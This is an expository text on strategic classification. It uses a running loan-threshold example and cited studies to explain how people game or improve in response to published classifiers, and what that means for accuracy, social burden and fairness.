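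One feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose the right payment is $3x$, the variance of $x$ is 1, and a person moves by $g\beta$, where the ease of moving $g$ is 1 for a random half of people and 10 for the rest. Moving then raises a person's payment by $g\beta^2$. The variance of $g$ is 20.25, so once the intercept is right, the mean squared error is

$$(3 - \beta)^2 + 20.25\,\beta^4.$$

The error is about 1,640 at $\beta = 3$, the best weight if nobody moves. It reaches its minimum, about 7.3, near $\beta = 0.4$. The smaller weight fits the original data worse but reduces the effect of differences in people's ability to move. If everyone found moving equally easy, the second term would vanish and the best weight would remain 3.

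The chance of getting caught also affects how far people move. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the learner check some applications for false information. A person considering faking a feature adds the expected penalty to the cost of the change. Suppose every move on the line is a fake, the bank detects 18% of fakes, and a detected applicant ends up 2 worse off than an accepted one, so the expected penalty is 0.36. With squared costs, people then move only if the distance is less than 0.8, because $0.8^2 + 0.36 = 1$. A response model fitted at a bank that rarely checks would overstate movement at one that checks often, even if the applicants and the classifier were identical.

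### Mistakes about costs

On the line, small mistakes about costs do little harm. If the true cost of moving a distance $d$ is $d^2$ but the bank thinks it is $kd^2$, the bank expects people to move up to $1/\sqrt{k}$ and sets the threshold there.

- If the bank's estimate is 10% too high, the threshold is 0.95 and the error is 1.2%.
- If the estimate is twice the true cost, the threshold is 0.71 and the error is 7.3%.
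- If the estimate is half the true cost, the threshold is 1.41 and the error is 10.4%.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that, in the worst case, even a tiny mistake about costs can make half of all decisions wrong on a population constructed to produce such errors. To estimate the harm in an ordinary population, a learner would also need to know how many people are close to changing their decision, and how many of them are qualified.

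In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues trained a learner with assumed costs that were twice the true ones and left out how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. Its squared loss was 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a learner given the true costs and 3,961 for one that did not account for people's responses. The wrong model was far better than none, but the researchers chose this simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's test of restricted movement, by contrast, a wrong model did worse than no model.

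Estimating costs by experiment is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also tried cheaper methods. They asked 177 people, including researchers, staff of the Nairobi research centre and American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The predictions implied costs that were too low, but the correlation between these and the measured costs was 0.75.

Björkegren and colleagues also derived costs from answers to hypothetical questions. For the seven behaviours used in the income and intelligence rules, the answers implied costs between 3.8 and 5.9, while the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. The answers made all seven behaviours look similarly hard to change. Even so, the researchers predicted that an income rule trained on these costs would have an error of $3.64 when people saw it, compared with $3.59 for a rule trained on the measured costs and $3.88 for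 the standard rule. The survey therefore preserved about four fifths of the predicted gain for income, but none of it for intelligence. These figures come from the estimated response model, not from deploying the rules, and the same kind of model overstated the benefit of anticipating responses when the researchers tested it on people.

### Power over people

Even a learner with a perfect response model needs performative power, the measure introduced earlier of how far a firm can move people's data. It comes from joint work by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner with Meena Jagadeesan. Let $x_\theta$ be the data a person produces under the current classifier and $x_\phi$ the data the same person would produce under another classifier $\phi$. Performative power is

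$$\sup_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[d(x_\theta, x_\phi)\big],$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\sup$ takes the largest value over the classifiers that the firm could choose. The firm's options and the measure of distance are part of the definition, so two figures are comparable only if these match.

Before the bank on the line publishes a rule, its performative power is 1/8, since it can get a quarter of the population to move an average distance of 1/2. Suppose a rival offers nearly the same loan, so that acceptance by this bank is worth only 1/4 to an applicant. People will move at most 1/2, and the bank's power drops to 1/32. Publishing $t = 0$ would cause an error of 1/8 instead of 1/4, so the bank also has less to gain from modelling responses. If it used a response model fitted when it had no competitors, it would still choose $t = 1$, and its error would also be 1/8.

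A firm or regulator can measure power without a model of costs by comparing people randomly assigned to different rules. Each comparison gives a lower bound, since some other rule might move people further, and movements in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. In the Kenyan experiment, the visible standard rule for income reduced outgoing texts by about 17.5 a week, with a standard error of 11, which is too imprecise to establish a lower bound above zero. The experiment also doesn't measure a real lender's power, since the researchers influenced people by paying them about $3 to $4 a week. A bank's influence would depend on how much people need its loans and what alternatives they have.

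### Keeping the rule in place

The Stackelberg game assumes that the learner moves first, but publishing a rule doesn't guarantee this, because the learner may change the rule before anyone can respond. Zrnic and colleagues (2021) argued that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. The side that updates more slowly acts as the leader, because the faster side has time to work out its best response to each move.

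Suppose people on the line have responded to $t = 0$, and the bank is considering a threshold just above 0, which separates the two classes almost perfectly until people move again. If people need a year to change their scores and the bank retrains every night, the bank can make almost no errors for most of that year. An indirect derivative would help it little, because people's features barely change between updates. If people can respond within a day and the bank retrains once a year, the same threshold has an error of about 25% for most of the year, and the bank needs to anticipate their responses.

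Fast retraining also gives people less reason to change. Someone who spends a year reaching a threshold gains nothing if the bank has raised it by then. People who expect this may ignore the published rule, even if they understand it and could meet it.

For people to respond as its model predicts, a learner must therefore forgo some changes that would improve its fit to current data. In the payment example with one feature, the best weight is about 0.40 if the learner keeps the rule in place, but a weight of 0.71 fits better on the data this rule produces. If the learner switched to 0.71, its error would rise from 7.3 to 10.3 after people responded. If it kept retraining, the weight would swing more and more widely, to 0.27, then 1.21, 0.10 and 2.5.

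In the Kenyan experiment, each rule lasted less than a week, and the researchers paid what it promised. Because participants had little time to learn how to respond, Björkegren and colleagues used focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants when they joined. Borrowers who face the same rule for years might find easier methods, and a response model estimated from a single week would then underestimate how much they change their behaviour.

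## Do people become better qualified, or only look it?

A participant in the Kenyan experiment who made extra calls to pass as a high earner presumably earned no more afterwards. This is gaming, because she changed her features in response to the rule but her label stayed the same. A borrower who pays off debts to reach a lender's threshold may well become more likely to repay, and this is improvement, because the label changes along with the features. The same cost model can describe both responses.

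The example on the line has so far assumed that all movement is gaming. Suppose instead that anyone whose score reaches 0 becomes qualified. People still move up by at most 1. If $t$ is between 0 and 1, everyone who moves lands at 0 or above, so everyone the bank accepts is qualified. Everyone it rejects started below $t - 1$ and is unqualified. The error is therefore zero at every threshold in this range, but the share of people who end up qualified is $(3 - t)/4$, which falls from 3/4 at $t = 0$ to 1/2 at $t = 1$, where the only people who move were already qualified.

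The bank can't choose between these thresholds by accuracy, because each one separates the two classes perfectly on the data it produces. For the same reason, the gradient of the error is zero between them, and retraining changes nothing. The threshold that helps most people is also the riskiest, because if the bank sets it slightly below 0 by mistake, the people who move stop just short of becoming qualified and the error jumps to 25%.

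A little gaming is enough to break the tie. Suppose that only a share $r$ of the unqualified people who move become qualified, and the rest game the classifier. The error is $(1 - r)(1 - t)/4$, which is lowest at $t = 1$ for any $r$ below 1. Even with $r = 0.99$, a bank that minimises errors would raise the threshold from 0 to 1. This change would lower the error by only a quarter of a percentage point, but almost a quarter of the population would miss the chance to become qualified.

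A bank that maximizes profit may choose differently. If a repaid loan earns $u_+$ and a default costs $u_-$, lending to the unqualified people who move is profitable when $r u_+ > (1 - r) u_-$. When a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank would choose $t = 0$ if more than 80% of these people improve, and $t = 1$ if fewer do.

### Which kinds of effort a rule can reward

Whether people game or improve depends partly on which is easier. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) describe a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to only one.

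Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone. But to replace an hour of studying, a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore make studying the best use of time by giving the test any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 of the grade. With equal weights, for example, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, a total of 40 minutes of cheating and copying could replace it, and no weights would make studying the best use of time.

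Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. Let $\alpha_{ki}$ be the amount that an hour of activity $k$ contributes to feature $i$. The least time that can replace an hour of activity $j$ is

$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\, y_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \ \text{ for every feature } i,$$

where $y_k$ is the time spent on activity $k$. It is never more than 1, because an activity can replace itself. If $\kappa_j$ is below 1, no rule that rewards higher features can get people to spend any time on activity $j$. If it equals 1, some linear rule makes spending all one's time on it a best response. A similar test covers combinations of activities, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights when they exist.

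The positive half of this result requires a grade that always rises with at least one feature, and a pass mark does not. The negative half also holds for pass marks if people prefer to avoid effort, since those who can reach the same marks with less effort will do so. With a single feature, as on the line, the test is whether gaming or improvement raises the score with less effort. If gaming does, no threshold makes people improve.

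Weights that predict well may not reward the right effort. If test results predict later success much better than homework does, a learner trained for accuracy might give the test 90% of the weight, and students would then do best by cheating. The learner could be required to choose a rule that rewards the right effort, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the set of linear rules meeting this requirement can be far from convex, so it is hard to search. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) also finds computational obstacles when features affect one another and people know both the rule and these effects.

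### Does designing for improvement require causal knowledge?

The teacher has to know that students learn by studying and not by copying. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that every successful method of designing for improvement must contain knowledge of this kind. In their example, a software company prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This preference encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages gaming if good programmers simply contribute more. The data on past applicants can be the same in both cases.

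They define the improvement caused by a classifier $f$ as the average label after people respond minus the average label before:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{before}}].$$

On the line, if everyone who reaches 0 becomes qualified, this is $(1 - t)/4$. Miller and colleagues say that a classifier incentivises improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise. The value of $I(f)$ is more informative than this label. If one in ten unqualified movers improved at $t = 0$, the classifier would count as incentivising improvement even though the other nine gamed. A threshold so high that nobody moved would count as incentivising gaming.

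The proof assumes a procedure that takes any population and any costs, and either returns a classifier that causes improvement or correctly reports that none exists. This procedure could be used to find the causal direction between two variables known to be causally linked, such as contributions and skill. Skill is treated as the label, and the costs are set so that people can freely change their contributions but can't feasibly change anything else. The procedure must then return a classifier if contributions affect skill, and report that none exists if skill affects contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair reveals the direction of every causal link. Observational data generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure must rely on causal information from another source.

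The argument is valid, but its premises limit what follows from it.

- The procedure has to be right for every population and every cost function, including very artificial ones. A bank that finds one good rule for its own applicants, by luck or by trial, has not solved this general problem.
- Changing a cause must be able to raise the average of its effect. Miller and colleagues prove this for a broad class of models in which independent noise is added to each variable. They also give an exception, $Y = \varepsilon X$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $X$. Changing $X$ then affects how widely $Y$ varies but never its average.
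- The result does not show that the causal problem is hard to solve. Miller and colleagues state this themselves, and a randomised trial can often supply the missing information.

A classifier can also make people better qualified by rewarding a feature that doesn't cause quality. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which $X$ affects the quality $Y$, and $Y$ affects a third variable $Z$, as study affects skill and skill affects a test result. The classifier rewards only $Z$, which has no effect on $Y$, but people may still study more if raising $X$ and $Z$ together costs less than raising $Z$ alone. In their quadratic cost model, average quality changes by $-C_{12}$, where $C_{12}$ describes how changing one variable affects the cost of changing the other. Average quality therefore rises by 0.5 if $C_{12} = -0.5$ and falls by 0.5 if $C_{12} = 0.5$. A learner needs to know what people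 can do and at what cost, as well as which features are causes.

### Training a model to give good advice

People may also follow a model because they take it as advice. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who uses a linear model of heart-attack risk. If alcohol has a negative coefficient, the doctor might recommend a daily glass of red wine, even though the coefficient may reflect only a correlation.

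Their method, lookahead regularisation, trains a model $f$ to predict well and to lead people to better outcomes. It assumes that people take a step in the direction that raises their prediction fastest, so that $x' = x + \eta \nabla f(x)$ for the features they can change. Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The training objective is

$$\min_f \; \sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max\{0,\; y_i - \ell_i'\}.$$

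The first sum measures prediction error on people's original features. The second adds a penalty whenever $\ell_i'$, a cautious estimate of person $i$'s outcome after the move, is lower than $y_i$, the outcome before the move. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums.

The estimate $\ell_i'$ is the lower end of an interval that should contain the new outcome with a chosen probability. It comes from a separate model because $f$ could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting very good outcomes in regions with no data to test those predictions. The interval model trains on the original data but gives more weight to people who resemble the predicted new population. A third model estimates these weights. Training updates the three models in turn.

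Changing $f$ changes the predicted move $x'$, which in turn changes $\ell_i'$. The gradient of the penalty includes both effects, with the interval model held fixed. Earlier methods use a similar indirect derivative, but for a different aim. Here the first sum ignores people's moves, so training does not reward $f$ for making people easier to predict. It rewards $f$ for steering them only if they are likely to end up no worse off.

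Rosenfeld and colleagues first tested the method on outcomes that follow the curve $-x^2$, plus noise. Here, people can end up worse off even when they follow a perfect predictor. At $x = -1$ the outcome is −1 and the slope is 2. Someone who moves by $\eta$ times the slope reaches −0.5 if $\eta = 0.25$, and their outcome improves to −0.25. If $\eta = 1.25$, they pass the peak and reach 1.5, where the outcome is −2.25. In the experiment, ordinary training worked well with small steps. With larger steps it led people to worse outcomes, and lookahead regularisation corrected this but made predictions somewhat less accurate. With the largest steps both methods failed, because people ended up too far from any data.

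In an experiment on a data set of wines with 13 measured properties, the producer could change some of the properties. Following the ordinary linear model improved only about 40% of the wines, and following the model that predicted best made the average wine worse. Lookahead regularisation raised the share of wines that improved to 100%, with little or no loss of accuracy. It greatly changed the coefficients of the changeable properties, sometimes reversing their signs, and compensated with small changes to the other coefficients. The resulting coefficients are therefore not a reliable description of good wine. When the producer could change every property, following the ordinary model already worked reasonably well, and improving on it meant losing some accuracy.

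In a third test, on the progression of diabetes, the method again improved predicted outcomes without losing accuracy. In both the wine and diabetes tests, the researchers estimated these outcomes with a more flexible model fitted to all the data. They did not change any wines or treat any patients, and they warn against drawing conclusions from the particular recommendations.

### When the label follows the features

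*From Predictions to Decisions* keeps accuracy and improvement in separate terms. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* combines them by measuring errors against the labels people have after they respond. It assumes a fixed outcome law $\eta(x)$, the probability that someone with features $x$ is qualified, so a person who moves from $x$ to $x'$ is then qualified with probability $\eta(x')$.

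For a single feature and a strictly increasing $\eta$, the paper proves that the most accurate threshold is lowest if nobody moves and highest if people move but only game the classifier. If labels follow the outcome law, the most accurate threshold lies between these two and may equal either.

The running example has a sharp line between qualified and unqualified people, which is an extreme case. For a smoother case, let the probability of being qualified at $x$ be $1/(1 + e^{-4x})$. This probability is about 2% at −1, 50% at 0 and 98% at 1. Half the population starts out qualified. The table gives the results after people respond, if the outcome law holds.

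| Threshold | What it is best for | Error | Qualified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy, if nobody moved | 16.9% | 58.3% |
| 0.30 | Number of qualified people | 7.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.73 | Accuracy, if labels follow the outcome law | 3.4% | 57.0% |
| 1 | Accuracy, if people only gamed | 4.9% | 53.8% |

A bank that takes improvement into account would lower its threshold from 1 to 0.73, which reduces errors and leaves more people qualified. It would not go down to 0.30, where the most people become qualified, because its only aim is still accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0 would cause more errors and leave fewer people qualified, since the people who moved would stop at a point where half of them are still unqualified.

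The same paper recommends the highest threshold to learners who cannot estimate the outcome law. It proves that the best classifier against pure gaming makes no more errors, when labels do follow the law, than the best classifier for people who do not respond. In the table, the error rates are 4.9% and 16.9%, respectively. The advice also holds if a fixed share of people improve and the rest game the classifier, because the overall error is then a weighted average of the two cases. The advice is safe with respect to errors, but following it gives up most of the possible improvement.

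When the law can be estimated, training proceeds in three steps.

1. The learner fits an estimate $\hat\eta$ on separate data and computes each person's best response to the current classifier.
2. For each unqualified person, it computes the probability of becoming qualified, $\big(\hat\eta(x') - \hat\eta(x)\big)/\big(1 - \hat\eta(x)\big)$. If a move raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.65, this is 0.35/0.7, or one half.
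3. It applies the strategic hinge with each person counted partly as qualified and partly as unqualified, in proportion to these probabilities.

The gradient includes the classifier's effect on where people land, and therefore on their chance of becoming qualified. For people who move, a higher chance lowers the loss. When people give up moving, their chance drops suddenly to zero, but the gradient needs no extra term for this jump. The shifted score is zero at that point, so the hinge loss is 1 whether or not a person is qualified.

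The alternatives tested included an ordinary support vector machine (a linear classifier) and the strategic hinge, which assumes that labels never change. The table shows the error rate against the new labels and, in brackets, how many people became qualified.

| Data | Ordinary training | Strategic hinge | Improvement-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 62.4 (153) | 15.5 (128) | 15.8 (104) |
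| HELOC | 38.9 (35) | 32.5 (17) | 22.0 (47) |
| Law School | 5.3 (31) | 30.1 (9) | 4.7 (41) |
| ACS Income | 40.6 (1,330) | 19.5 (725) | 6.4 (2,310) |
| Synthetic | 36.6 (148) | 21.1 (35) | 6.3 (192) |

The improvement-aware method does best on both measures in four of the five rows. The strategic hinge produces fewer newly qualified people than ordinary training in every row, as the higher threshold does on the line. The advice to prepare for gaming when in doubt concerns the best possible classifiers, so the strategic hinge's poor accuracy on the Law School data does not necessarily contradict it. The researchers also reweighted the classes when training both older methods on the Adult and Law School data, which makes those rows harder to interpret.

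The experiments simulated people's responses, used a logistic model of how outcomes depend on features, and kept only features for which a higher value goes with a better outcome. They show that the method can exploit such a relationship, but they can't show that real people's outcomes would follow it after their features changed.

### Does the old relation survive the move?

Lookahead regularisation and the improvement-aware method both assume that people who change their features will do as well as people who already had those features. Suppose 80% of borrowers with a certain certificate repay, and 50% of those without it. If certificate holders repay more often only because they come from richer families, a poorer applicant who obtains one still has a 50% chance of repaying, but a model estimated from these borrowers would predict 80%. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that observational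 data cannot test the assumption, and that lookahead regularisation could make outcomes worse where the assumption fails.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the assumption of a single outcome law and separates features that affect the label from those that are only correlated with it. Its learning algorithm therefore has to account for both the changes in people's features and the changes in labels that some of them cause.

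A classifier that uses only causal features can sometimes do better when people move than when nobody does. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves this for populations in which a hidden factor also affects who is qualified. On the line, suppose a person is qualified if $x + u$ is at least 0, where $u$ is hidden and uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. If nobody moves, the best threshold is 0, and it misclassifies 6.25% of people because the bank can't see $u$. If people move and the score affects their qualification, the threshold $t = 1/2$ makes no errors. Everyone who moves ends up at 1/2, where they are qualified even with the lowest $u$, and everyone rejected started below −1/2, where even the highest $u$ would not qualify them.

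This threshold also stays perfect if people are willing to move further than the bank expected, whereas in the original example $t = 1$ has an error of 25% if people can move up to 2. Underestimating how far people will move does less harm when they truly improve. But the result requires that people can move far enough to make the hidden factor irrelevant. If they can't, leaving out merely correlated features makes the classifier less accurate, because those features still carry some information about $u$.

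Past data can't show whether people game or improve, but data from a deployed classifier may. In the original example, without $u$, if the bank publishes $t = 1/2$, a quarter of the population gathers at the threshold, and the bank lends to all of them. Half of them will repay if people only gamed, and all will repay if everyone who reached 0 became qualified. At $t = 1$, everyone at the threshold repays in either case. Since $t = 1$ is the best threshold if people only game, a bank that assumes gaming and chooses its threshold accordingly never sees evidence that could correct the assumption.

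### Making improvement the better choice

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, study what a learner can do when people can either game the classifier or improve. They assume that improvement is harder than gaming but tends to raise the score further, so people choose between the two according to their distance from the threshold.

In a simplified version on the line, cheating adds 0.5 to the score at a cost of 0.2, while studying adds 1.5 at a cost of 0.6 and makes a person qualified. People up to 0.5 below the threshold cheat, those between 0.5 and 1.5 below it study, and the rest do nothing. With the threshold at $t = 0$, the cheaters are all unqualified and the error is 1/8. At $t = 1/2$, they are all already qualified, so the error is zero. A quarter of the population becomes qualified at either threshold.

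Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find the same pattern in their more general model, where the gains from each action are random. A firm that anticipates responses sets a stricter threshold, only to increase its own profit. Unqualified people then improve, and the people who cheat are qualified ones who would otherwise fall short. But the threshold can be too strict. At $t = 1$ on the line, half the people who study are already qualified, and only an eighth of the population becomes qualified. The benefit also disappears if cheating raises scores as much as studying does.

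A learner may still have an option in that case if it meets the same people repeatedly. In Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, people rise or fall through a series of levels with increasing rewards. Skill lasts, but people have to fake a score again each time. If a share $\gamma$ of skill survives to the next round, and people value the next round's rewards at $\beta$ times today's, they will never improve when

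$$(1 - \beta\gamma)\, c^+ > c^-,$$

where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the costs of raising the score by one unit through improvement and gaming. Suppose improvement costs 2, gaming costs 1, and 80% of skill survives. With $\beta = 0.9$, the effective cost of improvement is 0.56 and the learner may be able to encourage it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 1.2, and no sequence of thresholds will.

The thresholds also have to suit the people who face them. In this model, reaching a higher level brings better teaching or other help that adds to a person's skill. If the threshold is too low, people may reach the next level by gaming and rely on that help afterwards. If it is too high, keeping up the required skill takes too much effort, so people who can reach the threshold do so by gaming and the others give up. Between these extremes, people who are close enough to the threshold improve. Huang and colleagues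 prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable sequence of thresholds can bring people to any level through honest effort alone.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) shows that levels can be designed so that a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves. But someone who compares only the immediate effort and reward will game at every level, because gaming takes less effort each time. Most people in the college-application experiment failed to divide their effort well between unequally weighted features even in a single round. Planning effort over many rounds is harder, so a promotion scheme that works for perfect planners could still lead many real people to game.

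## Who bears the cost when the classifier is trained for accuracy?

Suppose again that people can change their scores but not whether they are qualified, that acceptance is worth 1, and that the cost of moving equals the distance moved. At any threshold between −1 and 2 on the line, a quarter of the population moves an average distance of 1/2, so the average cost across the population is 1/8 per person. Raising the threshold from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ leaves this average unchanged but shifts the entire cost from the unqualified to the qualified. Each group is half the population, so whichever group bears the cost loses an average of 1/4 of the value of acceptance per member.

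In the table, utility is the value of acceptance (zero for those rejected) minus the cost of moving. The next part explains the last column.

| Threshold $t$ | Error | Average utility, qualified | Average utility, unqualified | Average utility, everyone | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 15/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
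| 3/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 9/16 |

The most accurate threshold, $t = 1$, leaves both groups worse off by 1/4 than $t = 0$ does. The unqualified lose because half of them would have passed at $t = 0$. Whether this loss should count is debatable, since a loan to someone who will default may leave that person worse off. The loss to the qualified is harder to dismiss. At $t = 1$ the bank accepts exactly the people it would accept at $t = 0$ if nobody could move, but half of the qualified lose out because they must now move to pass.

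### Social burden

Milli and colleagues introduced a measure of this second loss. The social burden of a classifier is the expected cost that a qualified person must pay to pass:

$$B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f_\theta(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; y = 1\Big].$$

On the line, the burden is $t^2/4$ for $t$ between 0 and 2. It includes the cost of passing even for people who would give up instead. At $t = 3/2$, for example, qualified people who start below 1/2 give up, but the burden still includes what it would cost each of them to pass, which is between 1 and 3/2.

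Milli and colleagues prefer this measure to average utility because it needs only a cost function, while average utility is meaningful only if people respond as the model assumes. They leave out unqualified people because it is unclear whether making acceptance easier benefits them, so the burden at $t = 0$ is zero even though the average cost per person is 1/8.

The paper's main theorem assumes that a move costs more the more it raises a person's chance of being qualified, and that moving down is free. Under this assumption, every classifier has the same accuracy and burden as some threshold on that chance. As the threshold rises, accuracy after people respond rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden on qualified people never falls. Any classifier more accurate than the naive one, which is chosen as if nobody moved, therefore has a higher burden. Past the peak, a higher threshold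 is worse for the learner and no better for qualified people, so the only thresholds worth considering lie between the naive one and the most accurate.

The line is too simple to meet their conditions exactly, but the same trade-off holds between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. As the threshold falls, the same added error reduces the burden by a smaller amount. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 adds 2.5 percentage points of error and cuts the burden by 19%. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0 adds the same error, but the burden was already only 0.0025.

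Retraining can end at a threshold that burdens applicants less than the most accurate one does. On the line, every threshold from 1/2 to 1 is stable, and $t = 1/2$ has a quarter of the burden of $t = 1$. Milli and colleagues proved that, with continuous costs, the equilibria of the game with simultaneous choices form an interval of this kind, with the most accurate threshold at the top. They also describe cases where a compromise makes sense, such as an aid organisation using a classifier after a disaster. It should not make people who need help go to great lengths to prove their need, but it must also avoid giving much of its aid to people who game the rule.

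### When moving costs some people more

In the models so far, everyone finds it equally hard to change their features. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a learner that must publish one rule for two groups, one of which finds it harder to change its features. Its example is the SAT, the American college admission test, for which richer families can buy preparation courses.

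Suppose half the people on the line belong to group A, whose effort equals the distance they move, and half to group B, whose effort is twice the distance. Both groups have the same scores and the same share of qualified people. Members of A will move a distance of up to 1 and members of B up to 1/2, so the perfect threshold is 1 for A and 1/2 for B.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of A wrongly accepted | Share of B wrongly rejected | Overall error | Burden on A | Burden on B |
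|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 3/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 9/64 | 9/32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Errors in group A always favour the person misclassified, and errors in group B always hurt them. Hu and colleagues proved that this holds for every threshold a sensible learner would choose, however it weighs the two kinds of error. They proved the same for several features when costs are linear.

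The overall error is the same in every row, so a bank that only counts errors has no reason to prefer one row to another. It turns away a quarter of the qualified people in B at $t = 1$ and none at $t = 1/2$. Hu and colleagues found that this tie depends on the shape of the costs. If a score gets harder to raise as it increases, and the groups' costs are proportional, the bank does best with the strictest threshold in the range, and all its errors are about people in B.

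Groups may also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming that each extra point costs everyone the same, they calculated that the difference in burden between the groups grew as the threshold rose, as they had proved it must under such costs. Because they assumed the costs rather than measuring them, the calculation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

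One remedy is to subsidise group B. If the bank pays half of B's costs, both groups will move up to 1, and a threshold of $t = 1$ makes no errors. The effect on B depends on the previous threshold.

- If it was already 1, the burden on B falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the bank stops rejecting qualified people.
- If it was 1/2, the burden on B rises from 1/8 to 1/4 in spite of the subsidy, because people must now move further. The burden on A also rises, and nobody in either group gains. The bank gains if avoiding its errors is worth more to it than the subsidy, which costs 1/16 per applicant.

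Hu and colleagues proved that the second outcome can occur when the learner chooses both the subsidy and the threshold to suit itself. In one of their examples, the learner pays 44% of group B's costs and raises the threshold from 0.398 to 0.546. To pass, someone in B with a score of 0.35 pays 0.47 of the value of acceptance without the subsidy and 0.99 with it. This doesn't always happen, and they point out that a learner can avoid it by continuing to classify people as it did before the subsidy.

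### How the response model affects the burden

The learner's assumptions about how people respond also affect the social burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved, for a single feature and a loss that counts errors, that a learner that assumes exact best responses chooses a classifier whose social burden is at least as great as if it had assumed any other response model in a broad class. The class includes every model in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth to them and lowering the threshold never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have passed.

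On the line, nobody in any of these models will accept a cost above 1, so at $t = 1$ everyone who passes started at 0 or above and is qualified. Raising the threshold further can only shut out qualified people, so there is no reason to go above 1 in any of these models. Exact best responses give the strongest reason to go all the way to 1, because every unqualified person who can profitably pass does so. The burden depends only on the threshold and the costs, so the highest threshold has the highest burden.

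For example, if some people make exact best responses and the rest stay put, $t = 1$ is more accurate than $t = 0$ only when more than half respond, as calculated earlier. Near one half, the two thresholds are about equally accurate, but the burden on qualified people is 1/4 at $t = 1$ and zero at $t = 0$. A small change in the bank's response model, such as in the share of people it assumes will respond, can therefore decide whether qualified people bear that burden, even though it barely affects accuracy.

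Jagadeesan and colleagues take the moral position that a learner choosing among models it finds plausible should not pick the one that does the most harm to others. This argument is strongest when the evidence can't distinguish between the models. If people really do make exact best responses, a bank that assumes otherwise and publishes $t = 0$ will wrongly accept a quarter of the population. But the exact model can also be worse for both sides. In the earlier example of people who misjudge the threshold by random amounts, a bank that used the exact model and published $t = 1$ would require more of qualified people and make more errors than it would at $t = 0$.

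### Putting people's interests into the objective

Levanon and Rosenfeld add a term for people's interests to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(\Delta(x_i;\theta)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives people's interests more weight. Levanon and Rosenfeld propose three versions of the regulariser $R$.

- For utility, $R$ is minus the sum of everyone's utility after responding, including that of unqualified people.
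- For social burden, $R$ is the sum, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could pass. With a linear classifier and a convex cost, a second optimisation layer can compute this.
- For recourse, which is a rejected person's ability to reverse the decision at a reasonable cost, $R$ is the sum of $s(-z_i)\,s(-z_i')$. Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the person's scores before and after responding, measured from the threshold, and $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The product is large only for people who fail both times.

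The response layer described earlier supplies gradients for utility and recourse as well as for the loss. The same method that trains a classifier to rely on people's effort can therefore also train it to require less effort from them.

On the line, utility and burden are even easier to differentiate than the loss. A person about to give up is indifferent between moving and staying, so her utility doesn't jump when she stops. As the threshold rises, each mover loses utility at a rate of 1, and movers are a quarter of the population, so the average of the individual gradients is −1/4. This matches the true slope, as average utility falls from 5/8 at $t = 0$ to 3/8 at $t = 1$. The burden, which is the lowest cost of passing, doesn't jump either. With exact best responses, ordinary differentiation therefore gives the right gradient for both, although it misses the jump term in the loss. It would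 also miss a jump in the recourse term, because a person's final score drops when she gives up.

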